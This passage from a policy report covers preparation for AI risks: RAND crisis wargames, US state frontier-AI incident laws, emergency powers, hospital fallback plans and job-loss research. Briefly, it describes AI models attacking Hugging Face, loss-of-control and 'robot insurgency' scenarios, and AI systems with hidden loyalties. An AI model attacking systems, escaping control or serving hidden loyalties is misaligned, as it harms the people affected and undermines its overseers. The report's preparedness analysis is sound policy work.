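- **Diplomatic contacts**, so that governments can cooperate within days. Players also wanted a back channel to China.
- **Targeted shutdowns** of vulnerable infrastructure that do not endanger the people who rely on it.
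- **Continued AI research during an attack**, to develop better defences.
- **Rules of engagement** for fighting an autonomous AI system.

The players thought some steps made sense whoever was behind the attack, such as strengthening the defences of essential infrastructure and military communications.

RAND has also run a biological scenario, in which an AI-designed virus escapes by accident and causes a pandemic while governments and other groups race to acquire similar weapons. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten exercises with 119 participants, whose highest priority was better disease surveillance and early warning. Their advice depended partly on whether they favored restricting AI models or concentrating on the people likely to misuse them.

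These exercises are good evidence that experienced people would find the US government short of plans. They do not indicate how likely such a crisis is, because RAND wrote the scenarios and deliberately emphasised loss of control in the first one. They also do not show that the tools the players asked for would have worked. RAND intends to test this by giving some of those tools to future players.

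### Keeping choices open

The simplest way to keep a decision reversible is to give it an expiry date. A legislature could let its tax office use AI to assess returns for three years, after which the permission would lapse unless legislators renewed it. But they would have little choice but to renew it if nobody else could do the work by then, so the law would also have to fund enough trained staff to take over.

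Ukraine showed the value of a human fallback in December 2015, when hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers. Engineers drove to the substations, closed the circuit breakers by hand and restored power within hours. A grid with no manual controls, or no staff who knew how to use them, would have taken much longer to recover. A tax office could test its own fallback by working without AI for a week each year and measuring the errors and delays. There is too little evidence on deskilling to predict how much practice its staff would need.

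Governments can also decide that some powers must stay with people. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Their statement is not binding, and neither country can easily check the other's command system. But it set a precedent while both militaries still relied on human officers, and keeping authority with people is easier than taking it back from machines.

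Treaties that AI systems enforce may need similar limits. A government could refuse to sign one unless it included a way out.

### Noticing problems early

Legislators deciding whether to renew a permission need to know what has gone wrong since they gave it. Three American states now require the largest AI developers to report serious incidents. California acted first, in September 2025, a year after its governor vetoed a stricter bill that would have required developers to be able to shut their models down. New York and Illinois then passed laws that follow the same template, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

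The main duties apply to developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and train models with over 10<sup>26</sup> calculations. These developers must publish a safety framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if harm is imminent | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
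| Yearly independent audit | No | No | From 1 January 2028 |

The law firms Goodwin (2025) and Fisher Phillips describe the duties in California, which include protecting whistleblowers. The New York date and deadline come from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), and the Illinois deadlines come from a summary by the software distributor Carahsoft. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) point out in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that the Illinois audit is the first of its kind in the country.

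The three laws reach well beyond their states because they apply to any large developer whose models people in those states can use. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* says that only a handful of models now exceed the computing threshold, but that analysts expect about 30 to do so by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

The audits may be less demanding than they sound. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains that auditors will check whether developers comply with the law's framework requirements, so a developer that promised little in its framework could pass quite easily. But according to Greenberg Traurig, another law firm, auditors must be independent and have expertise in the safety of frontier models, and the developer must publish a summary of their findings. Critics could then at least see when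 a developer had promised little.

The fines are small. Illinois can fine a company up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, which is 0.2% and 0.6% of annual revenue for the smallest company subject to the law's full duties. Only the state's attorney general can impose these fines. Wilson Sonsini notes that members of the public cannot sue under the Illinois or New York law, although Californian employees can sue a developer that punishes them for reporting a danger.

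Even a 24-hour reporting deadline is too long to stop a fast attack. In the British government's test, GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest break-in took just over five hours. Reports are more useful for preventing the next incident and for informing legislators that a danger exists. When OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, the public learned who was responsible because OpenAI disclosed it. RAND's players could not count on such a disclosure.

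None of the three laws covers the slower changes that worry Kulveit and colleagues. A developer does not have to report that a ministry's staff can no longer do their jobs without the developer's product. Governments would have to measure such changes themselves, for example by tracking how much of their revenue comes from AI profits and how well their staff perform without AI.

The state laws may not last in their present form. The Trump administration opposes them, and Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a bill in Congress that would override state AI laws for three years. By September, Congress had passed no comprehensive AI law. Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) explains that the states had prepared for a federal law by letting developers meet some duties through equivalent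 federal standards.

*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from AEI, a think tank that generally favours free markets, recommends starting with compulsory transparency, because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. Disclosure rules are also fairly easy to reverse. If they turn out to be useless, developers will have done some unnecessary paperwork, but nobody will have lost access to a beneficial system.

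### Limiting the damage

A hospital hit by a cyberattack needs a way to restore its computers as well as a way to report the attack. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) sorts protective measures by when they work. To help prevent a biological attack, for instance, companies that make DNA to order can screen requests for dangerous sequences. If someone releases a pathogen anyway, early detection and quarantine can slow its spread, and stockpiled vaccines and antibiotics can help people recover. Governments can then strengthen international rules to make another attack less likely.

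Most of these examples come from older dangers. Bengio and colleagues found little concrete evidence about how well such measures work against AI, and the right choice of measures depends on local conditions. Hospitals already know how to restore data from offline backups, while software that detects AI-generated images is much less mature.

Protecting one service may achieve little if it depends on another. After Hurricane Sandy hit New York in 2012, the airports reopened fairly quickly, but flights were still delayed because airline staff could not get to work by road or rail. A hospital with secure computers would also be disrupted if its water supplier's computers failed.

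Spending on resilience is also low. The UK AI Security Institute has awarded up to £4 million in grants for protecting society's systems. By comparison, OpenAI and its partners have pledged $500 billion over four years to build data centres through the Stargate project, which is more than £4 million every half hour. The OpenAI Foundation has pledged $25 billion, far more than the British grants, but that money also covers other causes.

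Organisations spend too little on security partly because other people receive much of the benefit. Suppose better security would cost a hospital £10 million, save it £6 million in expected losses and save neighbouring hospitals £8 million. The work is worth doing, but the hospital would lose £4 million if it paid the full cost. A grant of a little over £4 million would change its decision. Governments could instead make software suppliers liable for more of the damage from security failures, which would give suppliers a reason to sell safer products.

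*Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* (Simons, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) discusses the objection that talk of resilience makes AI seem inevitable and leaves everyone else to adjust to it. It responds by asking what companies that deploy AI agents contribute, such as monitoring tools that let customers spot a failure quickly. This is a reasonable answer if governments hold companies to making such contributions. Otherwise, a supplier that made hospitals dependent on its agents would unfairly leave the hospitals to pay for the backup.

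Governments also need a way to tell whether they are ready. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues, 2025) proposes measuring a country's vulnerability, its capacity to cope in an emergency and its capacity to adapt afterwards. For cyberattacks, the measures could be how heavily the country relies on digital services, how quickly its organisations install security updates and how many specialists it is training.

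They tried the framework on Australia and found several specific weaknesses, including in medical stockpiles and the screening of orders for dangerous materials. But they could not say whether Australia was prepared enough, because they had no agreed standard or comparable scores for other countries. They also left out loss of control, because researchers had not yet defined it well enough to assess a country's readiness. The framework can therefore help a government decide what to fix first, but not when it is safe to let AI do more.

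*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) argues that dealing with the cyberthreats that followed Anthropic's Mythos model will be crucial preparation for later threats. It also recommends developing AI specifically for defence. This is risky because software that finds security flaws for a hospital can also find them for an attacker.

### Checking who commands AI systems

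Better defences also protect whoever is in power, so governments need separate safeguards against leaders entrenching themselves. Soldiers can refuse an order to arrest the opposition, but an army of AI systems would refuse only if its developers had trained it to.

MacAskill and Moorhouse want people to decide in advance what an AI system should do if the president gives an order that may violate the constitution, and how likely a violation must be before the system refuses. A system that obeyed every order would serve even a tyrant, while one that refused too readily would give the company that trained it a veto over an elected government.

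A legislature could settle these rules in public and let independent testers check whether the systems follow them. The testers would also need to look for hidden loyalties. Nobody can yet reliably rule these out, so it would be unwise to give one supplier's systems control of the whole army.

Spreading control more widely would help for the same reason. MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend keeping data centres and the essential parts of the chip industry in several democratic countries, and making sure many groups can use the best AI. These steps are much easier before one country or company has pulled far ahead.

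### An American plan and a European one

*Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025), a report from CNAS, a Washington security think tank, recommends that the US government understand new AI abilities sooner, change policy faster and respond better to incidents. It names the agencies that should act on each aim. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's AI testing body, would lead on AI risks and receive enough money to do so. Other officials would write contingency plans and prepare compulsory testing in case voluntary agreements with developers failed. Companies and government would hold regular joint exercises to prepare for an emergency.

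Negele, Juijn and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI*, a study for RAND Europe, that Europe is not adequately prepared. Its AI companies are 6 to 12 months behind the leaders, and it hosts only about 5% of the world's AI computing power. They ask the president of the European Commission to commission a preparedness report, ideally finished within six months.

The American plan is much closer to something a government could carry out, but it is narrower, concentrating on national security threats such as cyberweapons, biological attacks and malfunctioning AI. Negele and colleagues also raise questions that follow from gradual disempowerment, such as how governments would replace lost taxes on wages and how democratic checks would survive if citizens' work mattered less to the economy. They leave the answers to the report they want others to write.

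Six months is quick for the European Union, where major policies often take years. But if AI research effort grew 25-fold a year, as in MacAskill and Moorhouse's projection, it would grow fivefold in that time. Europe could reasonably start on cheap measures, such as hiring technical experts, without waiting for the report.

Both plans involve setting up faster ways to make decisions before they are needed. Negele and colleagues suggest emergency procedures might begin when AI can work alone on month-long tasks, or when there is evidence of widespread job disruption. MacAskill and Moorhouse's proposed trigger is AI doing half the work of machine-learning researchers. An agreed trigger would help because gradual progress may never produce an obvious moment to act. It would need to be measured independently, since a developer could easily understate how much of its own research AI was doing.

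### Which measures suit all four views

Governments can act without first deciding which view of AI is right. The table gives a rough judgment of how several measures would work under each view.

| Measure | Sudden loss of control | Gradual loss of influence | Change that people absorb | AI as a normal technology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reports and protection for whistleblowers | Helps | Helps a little | Helps | Helps |
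| Secure infrastructure with manual backups | Helps a little | Helps | Helps | Helps |
| Disease surveillance and medical stockpiles | Helps a little | Little effect | Helps | Helps |
| Expiry dates on authority given to AI | Helps a little | Helps | Small cost | Helps |
| Releasing powerful open-weight models | Probably harms | Could help or harm | Could help or harm | Helps |
| Merging AGI development into one project | Could help or harm | Probably harms | Probably harms | Harms |

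The first four measures are useful even if AI advances less than expected. Disease surveillance detects natural outbreaks, and manual controls help after a storm or an ordinary software failure. None of them would defeat a superintelligent system that was already trying to take over, but they could make an earlier, weaker system easier to contain.

The views differ much more sharply on open-weight models. Narayanan and Kapoor generally favour these models because they reduce the power of a few companies, but no government can recall a dangerous one after its release. Merging AGI development into one project, by contrast, would put a single group in control of the result, though it might keep developers from cutting corners to beat their rivals.

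AI for civil servants is harder to classify. In early 2025, American and British officials in sensitive jobs could not easily use the best models. MacAskill and Moorhouse want governments to remove these obstacles so that officials can keep up. Kulveit and colleagues think the danger starts when AI replaces the officials. A ministry could reasonably use AI for advice while keeping enough people who understand the work and can refuse an improper order.

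Pacing AI research would give governments more time for all of this. It would be most valuable if control could be lost suddenly and least valuable if adoption is slow anyway.

### Emergency powers that outlast the emergency

Preparation can itself have irreversible effects. A government that can switch off every hijacked car could also strand people on their way to a protest, and a hacker who stole the controls could stop ambulances. Players in two of RAND's "Robot Insurgency" exercises raised security and civil rights concerns about such switches.

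A perceived race strengthens the temptation to bypass a government's usual procedures. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario*, describe six runs of a game in which players learn that China is spending $200 billion to build AGI within a year. An American company then says it has reached what it considers AGI and asks for government support. Players who believed that the first country to build AGI would gain an advantage favoured an aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing those procedures.

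Governments often keep emergency powers for a long time. President Carter declared a national emergency over Iran in 1979, during the hostage crisis, and presidents were still renewing it more than 45 years later. Under the original law, simple majorities in Congress could end an emergency. Since a Supreme Court ruling in 1983, Congress has needed a resolution that the president can veto.

Expiry dates help because legislatures are often deadlocked. Suppose that each year there is a 60% chance that a majority would vote to renew a power, a 10% chance that a majority would vote to end it, and a 30% chance that neither side could pass anything. A power that continues until a majority votes to end it has about a 59% chance of lasting five years, compared with about 8% for a power that lapses unless legislators renew it each year.

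Expiry dates on emergency powers do not always work. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Congress gave 16 new surveillance powers an expiry date, then made 14 of them permanent in 2006. The last two lapsed in 2020. South Africa's constitution sets a higher barrier, ending a state of emergency after 21 days unless parliament extends it and requiring 60% of members to approve every extension after the first. But when Covid-19 arrived, the government declared a state of disaster under a different law, which let a minister extend it month by month without a vote, and kept it in place for two years.

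A limit should therefore apply to what the government does, whichever law it uses. For a shutdown switch, legislators could require a court's approval within days, allow the government to stop only named types of machine, and divide the keys needed to operate the switch among different agencies. These rules would slow the response somewhat in a crisis. Preparing no powers would be no safer, because frightened officials would probably improvise broader ones.

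An expiry date on an emergency law restrains a government only if the people who enforce the law stop when it expires. AI adds a new difficulty, because any AI systems that enforce the law must also be built to stop, and someone outside the government must be able to check this.

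## What organisations and individuals can prepare

A legislature can require hospitals to keep a manual fallback, but only hospital staff can make sure it works. The same is true of firms, schools and town councils, which mostly need to apply ordinary contingency planning to their new dependence on AI. Individuals can prepare for some of the effects AI may have on their working lives, but research on job loss suggests that they cannot prepare for the worst of them alone.

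### Planning for the AI to stop

AI services can stop for reasons their customers cannot influence. Everyone who relied on Anthropic's Fable 5 lost it for nearly three weeks in June 2026 because the American government had objected to its foreign users. Ordinary software can fail just as suddenly. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed Windows computers around the world, and technicians had to repair them by hand. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, a RAND paper (Jackson, 2026), cites estimates that the outage cost American firms more than $5 billion and the world about $13 billion.

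Jackson expects AI to cause damaging incidents regularly. He relies on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued in *Normal Accidents* that some accidents are inevitable in complex systems because parts fail together in ways that nobody foresaw. Such failures spread if the parts are tightly linked and nobody has the time or spare capacity to intervene. AI agents connect systems that used to be separate and act quickly, so they can make unforeseen failures more likely and harder to stop.

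Jackson therefore wants firms to include AI failures in their existing plans for storms and power cuts. Firms should also be able to switch off a single agent, and should limit how fast agents act. For instance, a cap on orders per hour would stop an agent from mistakenly ordering a part thousands of times. Operators of power grids and other infrastructure should keep manual controls, even though maintaining them costs money.

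### A hospital department without its AI for a week

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose ten radiologists use an AI service that marks likely problems on each scan and drafts the report. With its help, each reports on 60 scans a day, so the department can handle 3,000 in a five-day week. It receives 2,800. When the service is unavailable, a radiologist who regularly practises working without it can report on 40 scans a day, and one who has stopped practising can report on 25. The service fails one Monday morning and returns the following Monday.

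| | Regular practice | No practice | Regular practice, and a second supplier takes over on Wednesday |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scans reported that week | 2,000 | 1,250 | 2,600 |
| Scans left over | 800 | 1,550 | 200 |
| Weeks needed to clear them afterwards | 4 | About 8 | 1 |

The department's most urgent problem on Monday is deciding which scans to read first. If the AI had been sorting them, somebody must now search an unsorted queue for possible strokes. A good plan would have the doctors who order scans mark the urgent ones. It would also name the person who decides which appointments to postpone, and explain how to retrieve a patient's earlier scans if the supplier's system holds them.

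The department gets through 200 fewer scans on each day it practises without AI, which is exactly its spare capacity for a week. It could easily make up for one such day a month, but one day a week, the 20% that Park and colleagues recommend, would use up all its spare capacity. A department that had cut its staff until they could only just keep up even when using AI would have no room for practice, and could never clear a backlog without overtime or outside help.

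The hospital also needs to know how accurately its radiologists work, not just how fast. Studies of deskilling do not yet show how much practice keeps a radiologist accurate, so the hospital should have a colleague recheck a sample of the scans from each AI-free day.

Planning for a one-week outage may be optimistic. After criminals attacked the computers of Ireland's public health service in May 2021, staff went back to pen and paper, and the service took about four months to restore its systems.

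### Suppliers, records and trainees

The second supplier in the example helps only if it can still work when the main one fails. Two companies may rent the same underlying model or data centre, so the hospital has to ask what each depends on. It also has to connect and test the backup beforehand, since nobody could safely do that between Monday and Wednesday.

Changing suppliers is much easier if an organisation can take its data with it. Since September 2025, the European Union's Data Act has required cloud companies to help customers switch. An organisation that uses AI should export its records, the instructions it gave the old system, the corrections its staff made, and a set of test cases with known answers, so that it can check whether a replacement makes different mistakes.

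Entry-level jobs are the slowest of these safeguards to rebuild. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market is still in the first inning* describes a 2025 study of American payroll records, which found that employment fell more for young workers in occupations highly exposed to AI, but not in less exposed ones. SCSP's *Preliminary Findings Task Force Report* (2026), from an American think tank that studies technological competition, urges firms and educators to build training pipelines now rather than wait for complete evidence. A radiology department, for example, could keep its trainee posts and have trainees report on some scans before they see the AI's answer, so that they practise their own judgment and still learn from the comparison.

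Employers may need to share the cost of training, since rivals can hire away people one firm has paid to train. Since 2017, Britain has charged large employers an apprenticeship levy, which they can recover by training people. But many spent the money on existing staff, so a levy meant to protect the supply of future experts would have to reserve some of the money for beginners.

Schools can preserve their ability to reverse course by having students take some tests without AI. In the Turkish experiment, students who used the ordinary chatbot did better in practice than those without AI, so a school that looked only at practice grades would have thought the chatbot was a success.

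Town and county governments need to find out whether their emergency communications depend on AI, and to rehearse working without it. Jackson also warns that firefighters can clearly cut the power to a burning building, but may have no legal right to disconnect a data centre when an AI agent inside it is disrupting the local grid. Even with that right, they might not be able to tell which machines to switch off, because many customers share the same building.

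### The comparison with civil defence

American officials treated household preparation as part of national defence during the Cold War and again after the attacks of September 2001. Jackson thinks AI calls for something similar. People who let an AI agent manage their money could keep a separate account that the agent cannot access, so they can still pay their bills if it empties the other one. People could also ask somebody they trust to check important medical or financial advice from AI. He also suggests a public scheme for reporting AI misbehaviour, modelled on the "See Something, Say Something" campaign against terrorism, although he concedes that the reports from that campaign had limited accuracy.

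He compares these precautions to firebreaks. None of them would stop a large fire, but enough of them could keep small ones from spreading. Many of the precautions would also help in a flood or an ordinary power cut.

The comparison also shows that households can do little about some dangers. A basement shelter offered some protection from distant fallout but none from a nearby nuclear explosion, and few American families built one. Similarly, a separate bank account protects someone from a faulty AI agent but not from the disappearance of their occupation. If a careless supplier can spread an AI failure to every firm it deals with, a careful firm's own precautions protect it less, so it has less reason to pay for them. Jackson cites research on terrorism that recommends business coalitions for this reason.

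### What losing a job costs

Many people who lose a job soon find another and suffer little. The most serious losses tend to follow mass layoffs. *Recessions and the Costs of Job Loss* (Davis and von Wachter, 2011) used American social security records from 1974 to 2008 to study men aged 50 or younger who lost a job after at least three years with the same employer, when that employer had at least 50 staff and shrank by 30% or more. Men laid off when national unemployment was below 6% lost the equivalent of 1.4 years of their old pay over the next 20 years, with later losses given less weight, compared with 2.8 years' pay for those laid off when it was above 8%.

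Equitable Growth's *The consequences of job displacement for U.S. workers* (2021) explains that when unemployment is high, more people compete for each job and more of them stay out of work for a long time. If AI displaced many people at once, they might face similar competition. The comparison with recessions is imperfect, because employers usually start hiring for the same jobs again after a recession, which they might not do after automation. On the other hand, AI could displace people while the rest of the economy was booming.

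Job loss also harms workers' families. The Scholars Strategy Network's *The Human Downsides of Job Loss in Good Times and Bad* cites a Canadian study of children who were between 11 and 14 when their fathers lost a job. As young adults, they earned 9% less than their peers.

These averages hide very large differences between workers. *Adjusters and Casualties* (Hanushek, Janssen and colleagues, 2025) found that most displaced workers recover quickly and that a small number with catastrophic losses account for most of the average. For example, an average loss of 1.4 years' pay could mean that four workers in five lose three months' pay and the fifth loses six years' pay.

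More recent American figures are mixed. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Displaced Workers Summary* (2026) counts 3.3 million people who, between 2023 and 2025, lost jobs they had held for at least three years. By January 2026 about 66% were working again, almost the same share as in the survey two years earlier. But among those who had gone from one full-time job to another, only about 49% earned as much as before, down from 62%. The survey does not show whether AI contributed to this.

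### Whether retraining works

Governments usually offer displaced workers retraining, and its results vary widely. *Providing Public Workforce Services to Job Seekers* (Fortson, Rotz and colleagues, 2017) describes a large randomised trial of the main American programmes. Offering people money for training did not raise their earnings over the following 30 months, but individual help from job counsellors did. Many people who were not offered the money found training elsewhere, so the trial is better evidence about the funding than about training itself.

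Some programmes have done much better. *Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?* (Katz et al., 2022) reviewed randomised trials of programmes that prepare people for jobs in a particular industry with strong local demand. The programmes raised earnings by 12% to 34%, but they selected applicants carefully and mostly served low-paid workers. It is uncertain whether they would raise earnings as much for a 55-year-old claims clerk, or for anyone if AI reduced hiring in the chosen industry.

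Benjamin Hyman's *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?* (2018) is closer to the problem AI may cause, because it studied Americans who had lost their jobs to foreign competition. Some officials approved more applications than others, so luck partly determined who got retraining and extended benefits. Workers who got this help earned about $50,000 more over ten years, although their yearly advantage had faded by the end. By Davis and von Wachter's estimates, someone earning $50,000 a year would lose about $70,000 if laid off in good times and $140,000 in a slump. The figures are not strictly comparable, but they suggest that even fairly successful retraining would make up only part of the loss.

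The American Enterprise Institute's *De-Skilling the Knowledge Economy* (2025) calls current American workforce programmes underfunded, backward-looking and badly matched to local needs. The success of the industry programmes suggests that the poor match to local needs matters a good deal.

### Which workers would find it hardest to adapt

*How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?* (Manning and Aguirre, 2026) combines a measure of how much AI can help with each occupation's tasks and an index of how well its workers could cope with losing their jobs. The index gives equal weight to workers' savings, their age, how easily their skills transfer to other jobs, and how many jobs there are where they live.

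Of the 37.1 million US workers in the quarter of the workforce most exposed to AI, 26.5 million are in occupations with above-average capacity to adapt. Another 6.1 million, or 4.2% of the workforce, are in the quarter with the least capacity. They are mostly secretaries, receptionists and clerks, and 86% are women (Manning, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring US workers’ capacity to adapt to AI-driven job displacement*).

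The 6.1 million figure counts workers who are both highly exposed and low in capacity, and is not a forecast of job losses. It depends on Manning and Aguirre's cutoffs, which define a quarter of workers as highly exposed and a quarter as having low capacity. If exposure and capacity were unrelated, about 6.3% of workers would fall into both groups, and the actual share is smaller. This is moderately good news, but it relies on what happened after past job losses. Manning and Aguirre warn that if AI made whole skills redundant across many occupations, people with transferable skills today might not find other jobs that use them.

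### What individuals can do, and what they cannot

Manning and Aguirre review research that found displaced workers with more savings suffer less financial distress and can afford to search longer for work. But in one of those studies, severance pay worth two months' earnings lengthened people's searches without noticeably raising the wages they eventually got. Savings therefore protect people better against hardship than against a permanent fall in pay.

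A second source of income helps most if AI is unlikely to threaten both incomes at once. Suppose a translator has a 20% chance of losing that work within five years. If she also teaches swimming, with an unrelated 20% chance of losing that job, she has a 4% chance of losing both. If she edits translations instead, the same software could end both jobs, and her chance of losing both could be close to 20%.

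People can also keep their skills in practice by attempting some work before they consult AI. After a layoff, it may help to change industry, occupation or region quickly. Hanushek and colleagues found that the workers who lost least made such changes sooner than those who lost most, though both groups eventually made equally many. This does not prove that speed caused their smaller losses, since people who get good offers tend to move sooner.

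Few households can save enough to cover the worst losses. In the earlier example, most displaced workers lost three months' pay, which a careful household might cover, but one in five lost six years' pay. Insurance is better suited to a loss like that. If 2% of workers were displaced each year, a contribution of 2.4% of everyone's pay would cover the six-year losses in full. If AI raised the yearly share to 5%, and two in five of those workers lost six years' pay, the contribution would rise to 12%, and the government would probably need to tax something other than wages.

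Insurance that fully covered lost wages would give people little reason to look for work, so real schemes pay less. The United States has paid some older workers who lost their jobs because of trade up to half the difference between their old and new wages, for a limited time. Hyman, Brian Kovak and Adam Leive found in *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers* (2024) that eligible workers returned to work faster. Individuals cannot buy this insurance, but they can campaign for it or join a union that bargains over how an employer introduces AI. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, campaigning and bargaining will work best while employers and governments still need people's labour.

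### Whether advice about resilience blames the wrong people

Critics object that personal resilience cannot offset a change in the whole economy, and that recommending it shifts the blame to the people harmed. Santens (2026), in *Article published for the Imagining the Digital Future survey of experts report*, argues that the problem lies with institutions that still treat wages as people's main source of income while AI reduces the need for their labour. Santens campaigns for a basic income, which would address that problem.

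According to *Building a Human Resilience Infrastructure for the AI Age* (Anderson and Rainie, 2026), many other contributors to the same survey, by Elon University in North Carolina, similarly wanted institutions to act first and considered individual "grit" insufficient. Their suggestions included employers prohibiting AI in some areas of work. Lee Rainie, who directs the centre that ran the survey, said in Elon University's *Building Human Resilience for the Age of AI* that the focus on institutions surprised him, because the questions had been about individuals.

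The survey records opinion and cannot show who is right. The researchers invited more than 4,000 experts, who were not chosen at random, and 386 responded. According to the Imagining the Digital Future Center's *Research Methodology, Topline Findings and Acknowledgements*, 53% expected most people to be somewhat or very resilient, and 45% expected them to be a little or not at all resilient. One of the optimists, the policy analyst Adam Thierer, predicted that adapting to AI would be humanity's "finest moment".

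The studies of job loss support much of the objection. Men laid off when unemployment was high lost twice as much as those laid off when it was low, and workers can't control the unemployment rate. Hanushek and colleagues found that losses varied widely even among people of the same age, sex and education laid off by the same firm, so a large loss is poor evidence that someone failed to prepare. The advice to save is also hardest to follow for the clerical workers who most need it. Manning and Aguirre consider them vulnerable partly because they have limited savings.

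Individuals can still benefit from preparing, because savings reduce hardship and some training raises earnings considerably. But these benefits are much smaller than the largest losses, which only governments can insure. The Centre for Future Generations' *Preparing for AI labour shocks should be a resilience priority for Europe* therefore recommends that the European Union test its benefits and retraining systems against a scenario in which half of all knowledge work becomes automatable within three to five years. The test would show officials whether they could help administrators, accountants and other professionals who all lost their jobs at once, while there was still time to hire more staff and change the rules.
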